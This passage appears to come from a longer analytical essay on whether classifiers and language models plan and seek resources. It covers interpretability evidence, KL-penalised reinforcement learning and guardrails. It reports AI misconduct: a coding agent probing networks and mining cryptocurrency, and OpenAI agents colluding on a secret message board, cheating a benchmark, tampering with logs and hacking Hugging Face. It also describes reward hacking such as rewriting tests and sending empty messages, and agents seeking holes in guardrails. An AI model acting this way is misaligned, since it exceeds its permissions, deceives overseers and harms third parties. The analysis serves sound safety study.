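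This network plans, but only over boxes and walls. Its training also rewarded it for changing the state of the game. Training on fixed data never does this. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a different kind of network on Sokoban, and in DRC on a small version of Pac-Man. They say it is still an open question whether agents in general learn to plan.

### Rhymes in language models

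A language model's best choice of next word can depend on what will come later in the sentence. According to *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026), a 2025 study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku by Lindsey and colleagues was the first to locate planning in a pretrained language model.

Rhyming couplets can be used to test whether a language model plans ahead. In an example from *Where's the Plan?* (2026), the first line ends in "fright" and the model completes the couplet with a line ending in "night". If the model computed the rhyme only on reaching the last word, there would be no sign of it at the start of the second line. The study counts a place in the network as compatible with planning if a probe can read the coming rhyme there unusually well, but as causally active only if replacing the activations there with those from a different couplet makes the model switch to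 that couplet's rhyme.

*What's the plan?* (2026) also divides planning into two stages. In forward planning, the model represents a word before writing it. In backward planning, that representation shapes the words leading up to the planned word. For example, a model that is going to answer "elephant" has to write "an" instead of "a" before it. The study reports evidence of planning in 23 open language models with between 1 and 32 billion weights.

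*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found less planning in the Qwen-3 family. Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line did change the final rhyme in the models with 8 to 14 billion weights, which is evidence of forward planning. But when the researchers undid that change and kept the words the models had written under its influence, the models went back to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time, so those words had apparently done little to prepare for the new rhyme. That figure is somewhat inflated, because the researchers used only examples in which the models had rhymed successfully.

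So next-word training can lead a model to prepare a word before writing it. This is further evidence that a network can learn to look ahead without being rewarded for its effects on the world. But choosing a rhyme a few words early is very different from planning events outside the text.

### What these methods can miss

A failed search for a planner is weak evidence that there isn't one. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* tried several methods that work on the residual stream, the running total that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to. These methods located the recall of facts, but all of them failed to find the rhyme planning, which appeared only when the researchers broke the computation into sparse features. Anyone who had used only the residual-stream methods could have concluded that the models don't plan. However, *What's the plan?* changed rhymes by adding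 an average difference between activations, so success may depend on details of the method.

Researchers also tend to find only what they know to look for. Jenner and colleagues used puzzles with a known best line because they couldn't easily have recognized look-ahead along another line. Bush and colleagues had to guess which concepts a Sokoban planner would use before they could train probes for them. Guessing the concepts is fairly easy for boxes on a grid, but would be much harder for a plan involving a clinic and its suppliers.

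Probes can err in the other direction by finding information that the network doesn't use. In the 2024 Sokoban study, a probe for which box the agent would push next scored a fairly good F-measure of 74.2 out of 100. But editing the activations to indicate a different box changed the agent's behavior to match in only 5.5% of cases. The probe for box directions scored 86.4, and editing the directions it read from the activations changed the behavior to match about half the time.

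The best-understood planner is a small network that has about a million weights and plays one game. Taufeeque and colleagues believe that nobody has described a network of comparable complexity in more detail. Explanations of large language models usually cover one prompt at a time. A larger network might plan the same way, or it might use many partial methods that researchers could not discover by studying any single circuit.

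### What would count as a plan about the world

The Sokoban work suggests what to look for in a classifier. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) has a checklist for planning in such agents, which includes representing consequences several steps ahead, refining the plan as the network computes, and revising it when a route is blocked or worse than another.

Suppose a clinic classifies moles with a general model that reads instructions as well as images. In the instructions, the clinic tells the model that it will buy it a faster computer if the model's average score this month is above 0.8. To show that the model plans over real events, researchers would first need to find that its activations represent the purchase. They would also need to find representations of what would follow from different scores, not just the one it gives.

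Researchers would then have to change the represented consequence while keeping the picture the same. Suppose the score rises when the model represents a high score as leading to the purchase of the computer. If the rise disappears when researchers edit that representation, the prospect of the computer is affecting the diagnosis. They should also repeat the test with an equally prominent consequence that is of no use to the model, such as new chairs for the waiting room. If the chairs raise the score as much as the computer does, the model is probably reacting only to the wording. The evidence that the model is planning would be stronger still if it switched to another way of getting the computer when the first one stopped working.

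This test is harder to run on a network trained only on skin images, because researchers can't give it information about what its answers will lead to. They could probe it for information about later events, such as whether a doctor ordered a biopsy. But finding that information would be weak evidence of planning, since suspicious-looking moles get more biopsies and the network already detects how suspicious a mole looks. Not finding it would be stronger evidence against planning if the researchers had first trained a similar network to plan and shown that their methods could detect the planning.

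## Language models, a family of classifiers that became agents

Language models are a family of classifiers that improved enormously, and some systems built from them have broken into other people's computers. They first did the same kind of job as the melanoma network, choosing among words instead of diagnoses. Engineers later added rewards and tools, so working out which change had which effect takes some care.

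### Predicting the next token

In pretraining, its first stage of training, a language model reads some text and gives a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or part of a word. The possible tokens are the model's categories, and there are usually 100,000 or more of them. Nobody has to label the examples, because the right answer is the token that comes next in the text.

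Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". If a model is given "I really like" and assigns "chocolate" a probability of 0.25, the loss for that token is −ln 0.25, or 1.39. If it also gave "really" a probability of 0.05 and "like" 0.30, their losses are 3.00 and 1.20, and the average over the three tokens is 1.86. This average is the cross-entropy loss, or log-perplexity. Perplexity is e^1.86, or about 6.4, so the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among six or seven equally likely tokens.

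As with the mole, the gradient for each token's score is p − y, where y is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for all the others. For "chocolate" the gradient is −0.75, so training raises its score. A wrong candidate such as "music", with a probability of 0.10, has a gradient of +0.10, so training lowers its score. The calculation doesn't include anything that happens after somebody reads the prediction, so the theorem of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues covers this stage of training.

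### How far prediction has improved

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI developers mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of data. The post, from 22 November 2026, gives the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed set of internal code excluded from their training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

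These differences are averages per token, so even small ones add up over a passage. A fall from 0.99 to 0.76 raises the typical probability of the right token from 37% to 47%. Over 100 tokens the gains multiply, and the later model gives the same text a probability about e^23, or ten billion, times higher.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to the loss figures for OpenAI's models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall of 0.1 would take four and a half years at the old rate and about eight months at the new one. The forum user gw thinks the explanation is mundane (*gw's Shortform*, 2026): OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and then applied two years of research and a backlog of computing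 power all at once.

There are also doubts about the measurements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4o splits text into tokens differently from GPT-4, and that the figures may not correct for this. The set of test code is small.

For the melanoma question, the period when the loss barely changed may be more informative than the period when it fell steeply. Mowshowitz notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. OpenAI's models became far more capable over those years, and he attributes nearly all of that progress to training after pretraining and to the shift to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI says that this kind of reasoning doesn't lower the loss. If the figures are roughly right, much of the change from chatbot to agent happened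 while the underlying classifier barely improved at classifying.

Two other analyses fit this. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with the same loss, scores on a broad index of capabilities still rose over time, about half as fast as for the best open models overall. Epoch AI, a research group, found that capabilities began improving faster around the time developers started using more reinforcement learning, more computing power per answer and written reasoning. The exception was a test that gives models no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code, perhaps because recent reinforcement learning hadn't focused on that kind of setting.

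Better prediction still matters because it gives the model more knowledge to use in the later stages. Raschka describes pretraining as the source of the model's knowledge. Later training lets the model access that knowledge, and the "harness", the software that connects the model to tools, lets the model apply it.

### What a predictor does by itself

A pretrained model with no further training continues text. If the text is half a recipe, it produces the other half. If the text is a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions, as in an exam paper. It can already plan a rhyme several words ahead, and it has learned a lot about computers and AI systems. But pretraining never rewarded it for changing the world to lower its future losses, so there is no more reason to expect that from it than from the melanoma network.

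Unlike the melanoma network, a language model predicts text, and some of that text records people or programs doing things. When the text is a log of an engineer's computer session, the most likely next tokens are commands. Anyone who connects the model's output to a real computer then has a classifier that acts, even though they never rewarded it for anything.

Developers now deliberately train language models to act as agents. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes ROME, a coding agent built on Alibaba's language model Qwen3. Its developers first trained it to predict about 500 billion tokens of programming tasks and general text. They then trained it on about 300 billion tokens of recordings of stronger models, such as Claude, working in simulated file systems and web shops. The recordings included failures that the stronger models had corrected, so that ROME would learn to recover from errors.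 The developers wanted this stage to produce a system that could form intentions and "maintain goals over time".

Training on fixed data doesn't reward a system for its effects on the world, but a system that copies a goal-directed worker well enough will still act like one. Its actions then depend on what the workers in the data did. Few of them took over servers they had no right to use, so a faithful copy would rarely do so either.

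### What rewards change

Reinforcement learning removes that protection because it doesn't train the model to predict what the people in the records would have done. *Let It Flow* describes the cycle for an agent like ROME. The model produces tokens that stand for actions, such as running a command, and the environment returns a result. These steps repeat until the task ends. A program then scores the whole sequence, and training changes the weights to make high-scoring sequences more likely.

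As a hypothetical example, suppose that engineers in the recordings run the tests before fixing a bug in 30% of sessions. A model trained to predict the recordings minimizes its loss by giving this first step a probability of 0.30, whether or not the step helps. Suppose also that sessions that begin with the tests succeed 60% of the time and other sessions 40%. If the model runs the tests first with probability q, its average reward is 0.4 + 0.2q. This is highest when q is 1, so reward training pushes the model toward always running the tests first, which would raise its success rate from 46% to 60%.

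Suppose one engineer in a thousand rewrites the tests so that they always pass. A model trained to predict what engineers do would give that action a probability of 0.001. But if a model is trained with rewards for passing those tests, rewriting them is the best action available, because it always succeeds.

Developers usually try to prevent this by penalizing the model for moving away from the predictor it started as. They measure the distance with the KL divergence,

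KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(a) ln[π(a)/π₀(a)],

where π₀(a) is the probability that the original predictor gives to action a, and π(a) is the probability after reward training. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best policy under this penalty is a reweighted version of the predictor:

π(a) = π₀(a) exp(r(a)/β) / Z.

Here r(a) is the reward for an action, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the bug example, the model rewrites the tests in about 12% of sessions with a penalty of 0.1, and in about 90% if the developers halve the penalty to 0.05. Both results start from the same predictor, which rewrites the tests one time in a thousand, so the difference in how often the trained model cheats comes from the penalty.

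### Why staying close to a predictor may not be enough

A developer could respond by strengthening the penalty. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this may not keep an advanced agent safe, because the predictor only approximates the people it learned from.

In an unfamiliar situation, a careful predictor of human behavior has to give some probability to some actions that people would never take, because it has no evidence against them. Suppose people would take an action with probability 0 and the predictor gives it 0.001. A policy that always takes the action then has an infinite KL divergence from human behavior, but a divergence of only ln 1,000, or about 6.9, from the predictor. Ordinary samples from the predictor will rarely include the action, but training an agent for reward can make it common if it earns a high reward.

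Their main theorem concerns an idealized predictor that considers every program that could have produced the data and gives shorter programs more weight. For each program that describes how the trusted people behave, a slightly longer one describes the same behavior until some event that has never happened before, then switches to behavior that gets nearly the highest possible reward. The two programs fit the past equally well, so no amount of data lowers the longer one's weight relative to the shorter one's. If the switch takes 30 extra bits to describe, the longer program keeps at least about a billionth of the shorter one's weight.

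An agent that samples from the predictor will almost never switch to a behavior that the predictor gives a one-in-a-billion probability, but an agent with a KL budget can do so by using about 21 nats of it once. After the switch, the predictor assigns a high probability to the new behavior continuing, so continuing uses almost none of the budget. The agent also doesn't have to wait long for an opportunity, since simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. The simplest of those events become more complex as data grows, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly.

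Cohen and Hutter used this same preference for short programs to argue that a process inside an imitation learner probably wouldn't know about its effects on the outside world. The low probability of the dangerous hypothesis was reassuring in that setting, but it offers much less protection once training uses a reward to search for unlikely things.

They also ran a small experiment with Mixtral, a language model trained only to predict text. Mixtral played a student in a conversation, and an agent that started from the same model played the teacher. The researchers rewarded the agent, on a scale from 0 to 1, for how positive the student's replies sounded. They limited each conversation to 256 tokens and gave the agent a total KL budget of 10 or 20 per conversation.

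The agent learned to send empty messages, because an empty message tends to get an empty reply, which counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and many empty replies fit into one conversation. With the larger budget, the agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more of them. It spent most of its budget in the first few turns, after which Mixtral predicted empty messages on its own. When another language model compared transcripts, it preferred the original predictor's teaching to the larger-budget agent's 89% of the time.

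A budget of 10 lets the agent always do something that the predictor expects in only one of 22,026 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep staying silent after remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". So the agent probably differed more from real people than from the predictor, as the theory suggests.

The experiment involves no power-seeking, and the paper describes the result as bad but not catastrophic. It also doesn't test the theorem's assumption that reward-maximizing policies are short to describe, because silence is simple for unrelated reasons. The idealized predictor also considers a much wider range of possibilities than any real network. But the experiment shows that a model can stay within a fairly tight limit and still do something that hardly any person would do.

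The proposed remedy is a more pessimistic predictor. It considers all the plausible models of the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three such models give an action 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the result is 0, and the agent cannot take that action under any finite KL limit. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks a person for help. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of this for a large language model.

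### A coding agent that mined cryptocurrency

ROME is probably the closest real case to a classifier that seizes computing power. According to *Let It Flow*, ROME's makers learned of the problem when Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from their training servers. Some of the traffic was probing the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining, which uses computing power to earn digital money.

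The team first suspected a badly configured network or an outside attacker. But the violations recurred at irregular times across several training runs. When the team compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records, the traffic matched episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The agent's logs showed that it had started the steps that led to the traffic. In one case it had opened a connection from a training machine to an outside address. It had also diverted some of its assigned graphics processors from training to mining, which raised the team's costs. None of this was requested in the task prompts or required for the tasks.

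The report calls these events "instrumental side effects" of tool use under reinforcement learning. The phrase is hard to make sense of, because an instrumental strategy serves another goal and a side effect has no purpose. Probing a network could be instrumental, since a coding agent might be looking for a missing file or a way to download software. Mining is harder to explain this way, because it doesn't fix bugs and it used up computing power instead of adding any.

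The mining is weak evidence of a plan because the account includes no quoted reasoning about money, no information about who received the coins and no description of any attempt to spend them. If the agent was seeking money, which is useful for almost any goal, this would be a striking example of the planned route.

Training could also have reinforced the mining by accident. In the basic method that ROME's training builds on, a successful episode makes every action in it more likely, including those that contributed nothing. If the agent happened to mine in three episodes and two of them succeeded for other reasons, training could slightly strengthen the habit. This effect should even out over many episodes, because useless actions also occur in failed ones. ROME's training also assigned credit to separate chunks of each episode, which should help to tell useful steps from useless ones. Accidental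 reinforcement might therefore sustain a mining habit for a while, but it doesn't explain how the habit began.

The mining most likely originated in the model's training text. Criminals often use hijacked cloud machines to mine cryptocurrency, and plenty of public writing describes it. A model that has learned to predict what people do with a command line and a powerful graphics processor would give mining some small probability, and reinforcement learning involves so many attempts that even a rare continuation will sometimes appear. If this explanation is right, the model was imitating its training text, but its commands ran on real machines.

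An outside cause can't be ruled out completely either. ROME's makers drew its programming tasks from more than 20,000 public code repositories. If one of them included software with a hidden miner, an agent that installed and ran it would leave logs much like those in the report, in which the agent started the steps that led to the traffic. This explanation fits the outside connection less well because, according to the report, the agent both set it up and used it.

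Publishing the logs would help decide between these readings. If episodes with mining scored no higher than others, and the agent never referred to the proceeds, then "side effect" would be the more accurate part of the phrase.

Whatever the cause, ROME, unlike the melanoma network, could run commands on real machines and had learned from text what those machines can do. Its developers responded by building training tasks with hidden security traps, along with examples of agents completing them safely.

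### What OpenAI's agents were after

The motive is clearer in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Scientific American reported that OpenAI had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model on ExploitGym, which measures how well models can exploit known software flaws. To see the models' full abilities, OpenAI had loosened the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking. According to this early account, the agents broke into Hugging Face to get the test's hidden answers.

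Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt later investigated the agents on behalf of METR, in six days of work at OpenAI's offices. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be working separately, had been sharing a message board that nobody had authorized. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports more than 70,000 messages. According to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026), within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked on the whole test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it, and tried to tamper with logs.

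So the agents already had the answers and were worried about getting caught. iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating* reports that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face to find out how a scoring check worked, but that check didn't exist.

This was an instrumental strategy in the full sense. The agents were pursuing a high score, worked out that information on another company's computers might help, and went after it. They planned this, whereas the ROME account doesn't establish that the mining was planned. But they sought information about the scoring, not computing power for its own sake.

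The argument that a system close to a perfect score has little to gain from theft assumes that the system knows how well it is doing. An agent that thinks a hidden check will probably reject its work may expect a score near zero, even if no such check exists, so even a risky break-in can look worthwhile. Bostrom's machine that takes over the world to keep checking on its one paperclip seemed far-fetched partly because the extra certainty was worth so little. Here, hundreds of agents spent days seeking extra certainty, though with a much smaller target.

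iTnews reports that the investigators relied heavily on AI to analyze the transcripts and couldn't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol was lying, which weakens the findings about motive. OpenAI has also revised its account and now traces the start of the incident to May, seven weeks before the break-in.

Both ROME and OpenAI's agents could run commands and see the results, so neither is a case of a plain classifier acquiring resources.

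### Why people turn tools into agents

If the danger comes mostly from what people add to a predictor, they could choose not to add it. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that people won't keep making that choice, for two reasons.

Language models became agents partly for economic reasons. A tool that only gives advice has to wait for a person to read the advice and act on it, which is slow and expensive. A company that lets its system act directly can do more work at a lower cost, and its competitors will have to follow.

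Agents are also better than tools at the tools' own job. A system that can choose its actions can choose which data to learn from, how long to think about a hard case and which outside programs to use. In an idealized example, a clinic has ranked 1,000 moles by one measurement, and every mole above some unknown cutoff is malignant. A system that chooses which moles to biopsy can start in the middle and halve the range each time, so it finds the cutoff with about ten biopsies. Ten biopsies chosen at random would leave about 170 moles in doubt on average. Real moles are much less tidy, but choosing which evidence to collect still helps.

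*Let It Flow*, the paper on ROME, makes a similar case from experience. It says that models that answer in one go, without feedback from an environment, are poorly suited to complicated work such as maintaining software. The team built three large pieces of software to turn a language model into an agent, and that much effort suggests that the change does add something.

Stuart Armstrong's forum post *Tools want to become agents* reaches a similar conclusion by considering what a planning tool would recommend. When someone asks the tool for the best way to achieve a goal with the resources they have, those resources include the tool itself. The tool may be cleverer than anyone else available, so for many goals the best plan will involve letting the tool carry it out. The plan might make this explicit, or it might have the user consult the tool at every step and follow its advice.

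The argument requires the tool to produce plans about the real world and to judge them by how well they achieve the goal, without counting the risk of handing over control. Despite the title, it doesn't require the tool to want anything. A language model that writes business plans could meet both conditions, but a melanoma classifier meets neither, because it outputs only a probability, which isn't a plan.

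Branwen's argument applies more directly to the classifier, because a clinic might well pay for a version that orders its own biopsies. That version's agency would be limited to biopsies, far less than that of a system with a command line, but the same commercial reasoning could lead a developer to extend it.

### Keeping a predictor as a predictor

Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the paper on KL penalties, wants developers to stop before that point. The safety case for his Scientist AI depends on harmful predictors being extremely rare and on training that never searches for them. The work on KL penalties helps explain why the second condition matters. Reward training would search for harmful predictors, so the system would not be safe even if only one predictor in a billion were harmful.

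Branwen's essay raises the criticism that if agents do better work for less money, customers will choose them over a predictor that only answers questions, however safe it is. Bengio's proposal partly answers this by using the predictor as a guardrail for somebody else's agent. The predictor would estimate how likely each proposed action is to cause harm, and the system would block the action if the risk were too high. Such a guardrail could have stopped ROME's mining even without information about why the agent had started it.

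Guardrails can also interrupt harmless work. If one wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless actions and a coding task takes 50 actions, it will interrupt about 5% of tasks, so a developer in a hurry may loosen it. The guardrail also has to correctly classify actions that an agent has selected from a great many possibilities, and an agent rewarded for finishing the task has an incentive to find the ones that the guardrail wrongly allows.

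A user could also turn the predictor into an agent without changing its weights. They could write a short script that asks it which command would most probably achieve some goal, runs that command, reports the result and asks again. Training that ignores the consequences of predictions makes the predictor less likely to suggest commands that serve aims of its own. But the commands would still be chosen to achieve the user's goal, and the most promising one might well involve getting more computing power.
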